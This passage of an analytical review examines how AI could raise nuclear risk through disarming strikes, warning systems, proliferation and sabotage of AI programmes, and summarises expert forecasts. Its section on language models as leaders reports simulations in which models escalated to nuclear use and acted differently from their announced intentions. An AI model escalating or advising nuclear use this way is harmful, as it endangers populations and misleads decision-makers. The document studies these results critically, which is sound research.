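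Pimpale would object that missile defence is a backup for the other four tasks, and he is right that this changes the calculation. If each of the other four has a 0.9 chance of success, the probability that all four succeed is 0.66. If the shield could make up for nine out of ten of their failures, the overall chance of success would rise to 0.97. However, a shield that could deal with one missed truck might be useless against one missed submarine, so it is most likely to fail after the most serious misses.

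The attacker would also struggle to know how likely it was to succeed. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that something works at least 99 per cent of the time takes about 300 successful trials in a row. A military can test a component that often, but it cannot practise finding and destroying another country's entire nuclear force even once. Fearon doubts that any AI system could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. To illustrate the scale, Pimpale's account of a 2006 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press gives 799 aim points for an American strike on Russia. The strike would have needed 2,890 warheads, even with Russian forces assumed to be on low alert.

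Leaders would have to make a political judgment about how likely a strike must be to succeed before they would order it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then risk the country's survival on that claim. Winter-Levy says most academics think that even a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless, because the rest would devastate the United States. But American policy has long been based on the assumption that losing two cities would be very different from losing twenty. A leader who shared that assumption might consider a strike years before one who agreed with the academics, even with identical technology.

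Two parts of Pimpale's plan also conflict. He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because the launchers would be in their garrisons and only a few submarines would be at sea. But he also thinks the plan depends on missile defence, and concedes that a shield of this size would be very hard to hide. Building it would give the target several years to disperse its launchers, build more missiles and send more submarines to sea, so the attacker would be unlikely to have both a shield and an unprepared enemy.

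### If AI improves very quickly

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much less confident about a world in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani says this "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes faster than they adapt, there could be periods when a country's nuclear forces are vulnerable, even if countermeasures are cheap, because its government may not yet have realised it needs them.

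They argue that other countries would notice new hardware, such as an ocean full of sensors or a huge missile shield, but might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already collected. Mobile launchers are therefore the weapons most likely to become vulnerable without warning, because radar satellites already pass over the regions where they operate. Better analysis would not by itself produce a missile shield or a way to destroy submarines.

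Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even then. Armed forces would have to test the new system and change their plans, and leaders would have to trust it. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, has argued that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer. Fearon finds this persuasive, while Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Problems that no computer can solve exactly often have good approximate solutions, so Geist's argument is strongest if the attacker must find every weapon.

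The other chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues differ from Fearon's mainly over whether fast progress is dangerous. Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and thinks the race to build such AI is itself the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks a long, uncertain wait would be worse, because governments would have more time to misjudge one another. Fearon says his conclusion does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, because he doubts that AGI would ever make a disarming strike reliable.

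Goldstein and Salib also give a figure of two to five years, but for a different period from Pimpale's. They wrote in March 2025 that the future of nuclear deterrence would be among the most important questions for strategic planners over the next two to five years, which end between 2027 and 2030. Pimpale's two to five years is the time a country would need to build its weapons after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and that period has not begun.

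## Could AI raise the risk before any such breakthrough?

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without making submarines detectable or missile defenses affordable. Militaries can already use it to interpret warnings and advise commanders, and a government can fear a rival's AI long before that AI threatens the government's nuclear weapons. Neither danger requires a scientific advance, so they determine the earliest dates in any range of estimates.

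### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement on the same principle in November 2024. Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026) cites a US law for the 2025 fiscal year, which adds that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the rule that a president's order requires human action to carry out.

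Most of these promises concern the decision to launch, not the assessment of warnings that comes before it. During the false alarm of September 1983, that assessment fell to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he judged it false. If software had done that job and passed the warning on, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to retaliate, but they would have believed that American missiles were on their way.

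The United States has made a broader promise. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that there would always be a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. That would cover Petrov's job. In the same statement, Cotton said that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions and that he saw opportunities to bring it into the nuclear systems themselves. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what "in the loop" means. The phrase applies both to an officer who spends ten minutes checking an alert against other evidence and to one who approves it in ten seconds.

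### How far AI has already spread

Cotton's statement is one of the few official descriptions of American plans, and Hays reads it as a sign of momentum towards using AI in nuclear command systems. Six months later Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into its formal decision procedures. Kimball claimed in 2026 that three militaries were racing to do so, which would be a big change, but he gave no evidence.

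Shanahan is more worried about indirect use, which he considers all but certain. A huge number of conventional sensors and networks feed information into nuclear command systems, or could. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about enemy troop movements, and the summary might end up in a briefing on nuclear options. The president's advisers might not know that AI had shaped the briefing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

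There is much stronger evidence that militaries have adopted AI for conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which uses image recognition and other software to help American forces identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people in one Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Such software could affect a nuclear crisis even if it is not connected to nuclear weapons, for instance by reporting that an enemy's missile trucks had left their garrisons.

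### How much do people rely on the machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, could make human control much weaker in practice than on paper. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than people of similar age and education in a nine-country survey.

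This result is mildly reassuring about training, because West Point teaches its cadets about AI. But the cadets were volunteers taking a survey of about 12 minutes. A duty officer with a few minutes to report a possible nuclear attack would be under far more pressure, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on duty officers.

Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better warning software could therefore make its remaining mistakes more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system almost never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 per cent. If AI makes false alarms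 ten times rarer, that chance rises to 9 per cent, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. An officer would see a false alarm about once in 27 years instead of once in three, so many officers would face their first alarm with no experience of false ones.

An officer can guard against a false alarm by checking it against a separate source. In 1983 the warning came from satellites, and ground radar did not confirm it. If two independent systems each raise a false alarm on 1 night in 100, both will do so on the same night only 1 night in 10,000. But if both depend on the same AI model and make the same mistakes, they will both raise a false alarm on 1 night in 100, and the second system will only make the officer more confident in the false alarm. Shanahan worries about errors spreading between systems in this way.

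The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who distrusted accurate software might dismiss evidence that an alarm was false. AI's effect on the risk therefore depends on how well people's trust matches the system's accuracy. That trust can change with training or after a single well-publicised failure.

### Language models as leaders

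Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play or advise leaders in a nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a preprint from King's College London, describes the most widely reported experiment. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and could depart from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

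According to Payne, 95 per cent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents turned into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

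The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because Payne's category of tactical use covers every action above a certain level of severity, including two threats. A game in which one side threatened the other's cities without firing a weapon could therefore count as nuclear use. The headline of the King's College London press release applied the same 95 per cent to nuclear threats, but at least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game.

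The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the instructions told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. A model may have escalated simply because these rules made escalation a way to win.

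Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, they went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne thinks the deadline made the difference, although he acknowledges that the scenarios also differed. A model being tested for military use may therefore seem cautious in one test but not in another.

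Jensen and colleagues got very different results by asking models for advice instead of having them play a game. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. A version of Claude slightly newer than the one Payne tested never recommended nuclear use.

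Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent comes from what each study counted. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the way each side responded to the other's escalation. Neither figure therefore gives the probability that an AI system would use or recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

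For decision support, the more useful finding is that the models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officials who asked a model the same question might therefore get different advice on whether to threaten a nuclear strike. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), although Jensen and colleagues point out that different countries may have good reasons to act differently.

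### What the simulations leave out

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models but not about human leaders. They plausibly suggest that the models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Private doubts rarely appear in the training text. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly criticises abstract games. Its author instead supplies a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, and uses it to explore specific situations such as a war over Taiwan in 2030.

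No government has said that it would let a language model command nuclear forces. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned about models advising human strategists, which he says is already happening. Neither experiment tested whether such advice would change anyone's mind, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. A military would probably give a model its own instructions and documents, which could change the model's behavior. Developers have also replaced most of the models in both experiments.

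The experiments are still a reason not to assume that a model will give cautious or consistent advice. To estimate how much the models' advice adds to the risk of war, a researcher would need to know how often advisers consult such models in a crisis, how often the models give bad advice, and how often leaders follow it. The experiments provide some evidence about the second but none about the others.

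### When a state expects to lose its deterrent

A government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its nuclear forces might enlarge its arsenal, adopt a policy of launching on warning, or attack the rival's AI programme. It could do any of these before the rival had a working system. Shanahan thinks that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear forces could be destabilising. Geist and Lohn made a similar point about modest progress in tracking missiles.

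A larger arsenal takes years to build, and it may restore the government's confidence that it could retaliate. Launching on warning is quicker to adopt and more dangerous. A country that already has warning sensors and missiles on alert could adopt the policy with an order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a country has a convincing false alarm once every 20 years, and that under the new policy its leaders would launch after 1 in 50 of them. The policy would add a 0.1 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war each year from the day it began, even if the rival's AI never worked.

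The argument for attacking first is older than AI. In 1995 Fearon explained preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state might sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it became strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

A simplified version of a model by the political scientist Robert Powell shows why the speed of the change matters. Two states dispute a territory, and each values a year's control 10 per cent less for every year it has to wait, so permanent control is worth ten times as much as control this year. If they fight, the winner keeps the territory permanently, but the war destroys part of its value. One state is declining relative to its rival and has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most control for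 this year. After that, it can count only on what it could win by fighting with worse odds. The table gives the value of each choice, counting this year's control as 1.

| Chance of winning a year from now | Share of value that war destroys | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47% | 20% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 20% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

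In this model, if the declining state's chances fall by 3 percentage points a year, the two sides can always find a deal that both prefer to war, but if they fall by 30 points in one year, no such deal exists. The same 30-point loss spread over ten years would not cause a war. Gradual gains in AI are therefore less dangerous than abrupt ones, and they also give the weaker side time to develop countermeasures.

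The last row is closer to the situation of two nuclear powers. If war would destroy 90 per cent of what they are fighting over, the declining state does better by waiting, however fast its position is getting worse. This makes a deliberate preventive war between nuclear powers unlikely as long as both can still retaliate. The risk rises if leaders think they can stop the rival with much less destruction, for example by sabotaging its computers.

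An abrupt gain in AI capability can also lead to a preventive attack only if a rival government foresees it. If the gain came as a surprise, rivals could only react afterwards. But AI companies publish their goals, and a foreign government that took seriously OpenAI's target of building an AI researcher by March 2028 might start planning its response well before then, whether or not OpenAI was going to meet the target.

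### Threatening to sabotage AI programmes

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this possibility. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival develop AI capable of dominating it. It would start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, go as far as striking data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, none could safely race for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

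The case for the theory is that data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, so a threat to disable one is credible. To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest measures such as agreeing in advance on how to rank acts of sabotage by seriousness, building data centres far from cities, and allowing more transparency so that a government does not attack a harmless project by mistake. They can reply to critics that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it.

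Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state can wait until its enemy attacks and then retaliate, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, or it may lose the ability to act at all. It therefore has to decide from incomplete evidence whether the rival is getting too close. The threat of sabotage could encourage early attacks in a way that a secure nuclear force does not.

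It would also be hard to tell when a rival was getting too close. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence service would have much less access. Important progress may also come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

Another objection is that sabotage might not delay the victim for long. A strike on one data centre would not destroy copies of the model held elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built it. The victim could repair the damage, spread its computers over more sites and become more secretive, which would make its progress harder to judge and the next attack harder to carry out. A nuclear-armed victim might also retaliate. A cyberattack that caused a brief delay would probably not start a war, but a missile strike on its territory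 could.

These objections seem stronger against the claim that sabotage would be a stable system than against the prediction that governments will try it. If so, the danger described in the theory is real, but the theory does not include a dependable way to contain it. The danger would be smaller if AI progress were slow or easy to copy, because a government would have less to fear from coming second.

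### Why this risk is the hardest to date

Software that can help analysts interpret warnings already exists, so the timing of this risk depends on when militaries adopt it, how they train people to use it and what rival governments believe about it. Forecasters have no technical threshold to estimate, as they do for the danger to submarines, where they can ask when a sensor will reach a certain range. Shanahan expects AI to enter nuclear command systems as well as conventional ones over the next decade, but a minister could speed that up or stop it with a single decision, which the next government could reverse.

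Outsiders might also miss the change when it happened. Governments keep their procedures for launching on warning secret, and the victim of a cyberattack on a data centre might mistake it for a technical fault. Satellites can photograph new missile silos but cannot show why a country built them. China, for example, is expanding its nuclear arsenal, and Hays describes it as becoming a near peer of Russia and the United States. Fear of American AI may be one reason, but American missile defence, regional rivalries and a desire for status could explain the expansion on their own.

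This part of the risk may therefore already have begun without anyone outside government knowing. A forecaster who starts the range at five years because no AI system can yet find every submarine would leave this part out. Kimball wants militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. Even partial reports would give forecasters data, such as how many warning systems use AI and how often their operators overrule it.

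## When might AI help someone acquire a nuclear weapon?

The fourth route to higher risk is that AI could help a new owner acquire a nuclear weapon. None of the main recent studies gives a year by which this is likely to happen. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, look five to ten years ahead, but that is only the period they chose to study. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model that produces dates, but they do not intend it to make predictions.

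The timing also depends on who wants the weapon. A government can try to produce nuclear material and build a weapon from it. A terrorist group would probably have to steal the material, because few organisations other than states have the resources to produce it. A group could also sabotage a nuclear site, which might release a lot of radiation but would not give the group a weapon.

### Why information is not enough

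A cyberattack is mostly software, so an AI model that finds flaws in code can contribute directly. An attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again within minutes. Mistakes are harder to recover from in biology, but biotechnology is a fast-growing commercial industry, and much of its equipment has legitimate uses in medicine and farming. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the models of the time were already increasing the danger from biological weapons.

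A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and AI can produce neither. Making either one takes specialised facilities and equipment whose sale governments control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check civilian nuclear sites, and intelligence services look for undeclared ones. The main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting the material rather than the knowledge, according to *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

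Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs two years to design a weapon and then eight years to produce the material for it. If AI made the design work instantaneous, the programme would still take eight years. Cutting production time by a quarter would also save two years. If the government worked on both at once, faster design would not shorten the programme.

AI's effects on the nuclear and biological threats differ in degree. Most of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that AI would transform the biological threat from unskilled groups either, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and cannot fully write down.

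### Which states would gain

In a year-long study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it most helps those who already have expertise and money.

Established nuclear powers have less to gain from AI because they have already refined their weapons. A poor country without a nuclear industry could not act on most of its advice. The country that benefits most may therefore be one with capable engineers and a civilian nuclear programme but no weapon. Even there, AI would lack the data it needs, because the details that would save such a country time are secret. The basic science has been public for decades, so a model trained on public text mostly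 repeats what a competent physicist could already look up.

The survey has some limits. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured people who advise governments. They published it in September 2025, and AI has advanced a good deal since. They name developments that would change their conclusion, including robots that can do delicate manual work and AI that can advance science by itself. Progress has been much clearer towards autonomous science than towards dexterous robots.

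*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the danger of a hidden programme. It draws on interviews with 32 senior experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. Several were seriously concerned that AI and advanced manufacturing could together make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. AI might make specialist knowledge easier to obtain, or help researchers abandon dead ends sooner. But the interviewees also stressed that it is hard to create and sustain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

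Shaw and colleagues describe the range of answers without counting them, so it is difficult to tell how widely the interviewees shared either view. They state that the study is not a consensus and does not represent any one interviewee. On secrecy, some interviewees feared that inspectors would lose their ability to find hidden programmes, while others expected cheap sensors and better data analysis to make hiding harder. Shaw and colleagues did not ask for a date in any of the six questions that guided the interviews. They also chose not to focus on how AI might help less capable groups get a weapon, so the study offers little evidence about terrorists.

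### The race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog model the disagreement over secrecy as a race between a country's ability to hide a weapons programme and the world's ability to detect it. They score hiding at 20 and detection at 50 in 2025. AI and other technologies raise the hiding score along an S-shaped curve that levels off near a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to invest in detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

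In their model, Allison and Herzog also assume that countries start secret programmes at a combined rate of 5 per cent a year, because about ten countries have the necessary knowledge and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in a given year. As a check, they count two such programmes that began and came to light between 1991 and 2024, or about 6 per cent a year. The rate can rise up to fourfold if hiding gets far enough ahead of detection, because more governments would be tempted to try.

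| AI progress | Initial doubling time of the ability to hide | When hiding gets far ahead | Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | Same chance with large, early investment in detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | 36 months | Not within ten years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | Years 8–10 | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | About year 2 | 76% | 59% |

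The third column is a poor basis for predicting the calendar year when proliferators will have the upper hand. It would give 2027, or between 2033 and 2035, but those dates come almost entirely from the doubling times. The seven-month figure is based on how fast some AI capabilities have been improving, and the model applies it to everything that goes into hiding a weapons programme, including the physical work. The ceiling represents the limits that materials and physics impose, but it restricts only how far the ability to hide can rise, not how quickly. In the transformative case, a country comes close to the ceiling in about three years, which is faster than real factories would allow.

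The 76 per cent figure also depends on countries becoming more willing to try as hiding an attempt gets easier. If they did not, it would fall to 33 per cent. Both figures are the chance of an undetected attempt, which could still fail to produce a weapon.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. When AI is advancing quickly, improving detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement. But at the fastest rate of AI progress, even large, early investment leaves most of the risk in place. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to control the technology or give countries fewer reasons to want a weapon.

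### Theft and sabotage

The Frontier Model Forum held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation. The participants considered only civilian materials and sites, partly because work on weapons would have required classified information. They judged the worst outcomes to be theft of weapon-usable material and sabotage that causes severe harm to people and the environment.

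They identified three ways AI could help an attacker: piecing together scattered public information about a site, helping to plan an attack, and deceiving and manipulating staff. Civilian nuclear operators have long been open with the public about safety. That openness was less risky when someone had to request and read each document, but an AI system can search thousands of documents and combine what it finds.

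A plan would still have to work against guards, barriers and alarms. Nuclear sites use independent layers of protection, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The most dangerous material has the heaviest protection. Someone who finds a public document about a site would therefore still have to overcome these defenses to remove anything from it. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI to make existing threats worse rather than create new ones.

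Staff may be the weakest layer, because an insider already has permission to pass some of the others. Shaw and colleagues warn that AI could use personal data to pick out employees of nuclear organisations and send each a tailored deception or threat. They argue that when employers screen staff for signs of disloyalty or vulnerability to blackmail, the employers assume that an enemy cannot create the vulnerability. Using AI to target staff would require no new factories or scientific discoveries, so it could become a problem well before AI helps anyone produce nuclear material.

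Cyber sabotage could also come early, because AI is quickly getting better at finding software flaws. Operators often make such attacks harder by keeping critical control systems off outside networks. In November 2026 the VCDNP launched *Outpacing the AI Cyber Threat*, a report on how nuclear regulation can adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) concludes that the people who protect nuclear sites will have to do most of the work of reducing the risk from AI, even though AI developers share the responsibility.

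Few groups may ever try to acquire a nuclear weapon. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed pointed out that most violent groups stick to familiar methods, and conventional weapons are much easier to get and use. They added that a group that needs a chatbot to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. These points are more reassuring about unskilled groups than about a skilled group with help from an insider.

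### What the developers' tests can tell us

An AI company cannot easily tell whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are often classified. Anthropic therefore works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads. Marina Favaro of Anthropic told WIRED that the NNSA had tested a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment and then tested later models, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

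Anthropic has published much less about nuclear risks than about biological ones. Developers publish system cards to describe a model's abilities and risks. The contents list of one Anthropic system card shows at most one page on radiological and nuclear risks, compared with several pages on biological risks, where individual tests are named. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 also concentrated on biological threats in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

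Anthropic's safety level for a model does not measure the model's nuclear risk. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had used the same level for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons.

We can infer very little from the lack of a public nuclear result. The NNSA might keep the details secret to protect its test questions even if a model gave no useful help, and it would have a stronger reason for secrecy if a model helped a lot. Anthropic's continued release of models is weak evidence against an alarming result, since the company would probably have delayed or restricted a model that the NNSA considered dangerous. But outsiders do not know what the NNSA would consider dangerous, and its tests of Claude do not cover other companies' models.

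Anthropic has published one nuclear figure, the accuracy of a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic built the classifier with the NNSA and US national laboratories, and it was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. This figure does not measure how much the model could contribute to a worrying conversation.

Defence planners also lack basic answers. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, drew up a research agenda for RAND after five workshops with experts on AI safety and deterrence. Their priorities include understanding how AI interacts with these weapons and finding better ways to assess the risk, which suggests that the Pentagon does not yet have a reliable way to measure how much AI helps a proliferator.

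### What would bring the date forward

For a state, the most important change would be AI that can solve engineering problems in a working plant, especially if robots could carry out its instructions. An early sign might be AI doing this routinely in legitimate industries of similar complexity. Higher scores on physics exams would matter much less, as would a better weapon design if the state lacked fissile material.

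AI could also save a state time by helping it buy restricted equipment, but the purchases might leave traces. NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies used machine learning to search more than 4 million trade records for suspicious nuclear dealings. They found 50 new leads and twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual searches had. The leads don't prove smuggling, and smugglers can also use AI to disguise their purchases. Whether AI shortens the timeline here depends on whether smugglers or investigators adopt it faster.

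Open-source researchers can already use public images to help locate weapons facilities. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute and his colleagues studied a North Korean propaganda video showing missile launchers inside a factory. They built a three-dimensional model of the building, compared its windows with satellite pictures and narrowed the location to two plausible sites. AI could eventually do this work on a much larger scale, although a government that knew about the method would be more careful about what it filmed.

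AI could also lead a country to acquire a nuclear weapon sooner without giving any technical help. A government might decide it needed one if it feared a rival's military AI or no longer trusted an ally to protect it. Several countries could probably build a weapon with the knowledge they already have, so that decision might matter more than anything their engineers could learn from a model. To estimate a date, a forecaster would have to predict the decision as well as the technology.

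## What probabilities do forecasters give?

Some forecasters have estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and others have estimated how soon AI will enter nuclear command systems. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of nuclear risk due to AI at a given date, which would connect the two.

### The largest survey of nuclear experts

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median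 was 10 per cent.

Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers. The first survey, in spring 2024, covered events that might lead to a catastrophe, and the second, that summer, covered policies that might prevent one. Williams and colleagues chose the topics after interviewing 14 specialists. Each expert had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. But most worked at universities and think tanks, and only five were born in Russia and one in China.

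Answers varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts gave answers between 1 and 18.5 per cent, so at least a quarter of them gave a probability no higher than the superforecasters' median. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. The two ranges were similarly wide in proportion, with the top about 15 times the bottom for the superforecasters and about 18 times for the experts.

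The experts' five per cent estimate is for a nuclear catastrophe, not for any nuclear war. The death threshold for a catastrophe is at least 47 times the combined toll of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, which killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. A war in which each side fired a few small weapons at military targets would probably not count. Several participants thought that limited use was much more likely than a catastrophe.

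### What the medians mean for five or thirty years

We can compare these answers with forecasts for other periods by converting them to annual rates. If the risk is the same every year, a 5 per cent risk over 20 years means that (1 − *r*)^20 = 0.95, where *r* is the annual rate, so *r* is about 0.26 per cent.

| Answer | By 2045 | Annual rate | Over 5 years | Over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
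| Median superforecaster | 1% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| Median expert | 5% | 0.26% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Median member of the public | 10% | 0.53% | 2.6% | 15% |
| Expert at the 75th percentile | 18.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 26% |

The last column extrapolates ten years past the date in the survey. The assumption of a constant rate is convenient, but anyone who expects AI to change the nuclear balance in the 2030s would reject it.

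### Which events would change the forecasts

Williams and colleagues also asked about events that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated each event's probability and how their forecast of catastrophe would change if they knew the event would happen. A war counted if it caused more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, but a Chinese invasion of Taiwan counted regardless of the death toll.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: effect on risk | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: effect on risk |
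| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War between Russia and the United States | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| War between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | × 3 | 5.5% | × 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
| War between India and Pakistan | 20% | × 1.4 | 6.5% | × 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | × 1.5 | 30% | × 1.2 |
| A non-state group acquires a nuclear weapon | 1% | × 2 | 0.3% | × 1.8 |

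A war between Russia and the United States would raise the experts' forecasts most, but an invasion of Taiwan may contribute more to the total because they consider it five times as likely. An expert who gave the median answer to every question would raise her forecast from 5 to 11.5 per cent if China invaded. She would give the invasion a 25 per cent chance, so that scenario accounts for 2.9 of her 5 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for a war between Russia and the United States. If she learned that China would not invade by 2030, her forecast would fall to about 2.8 per cent.

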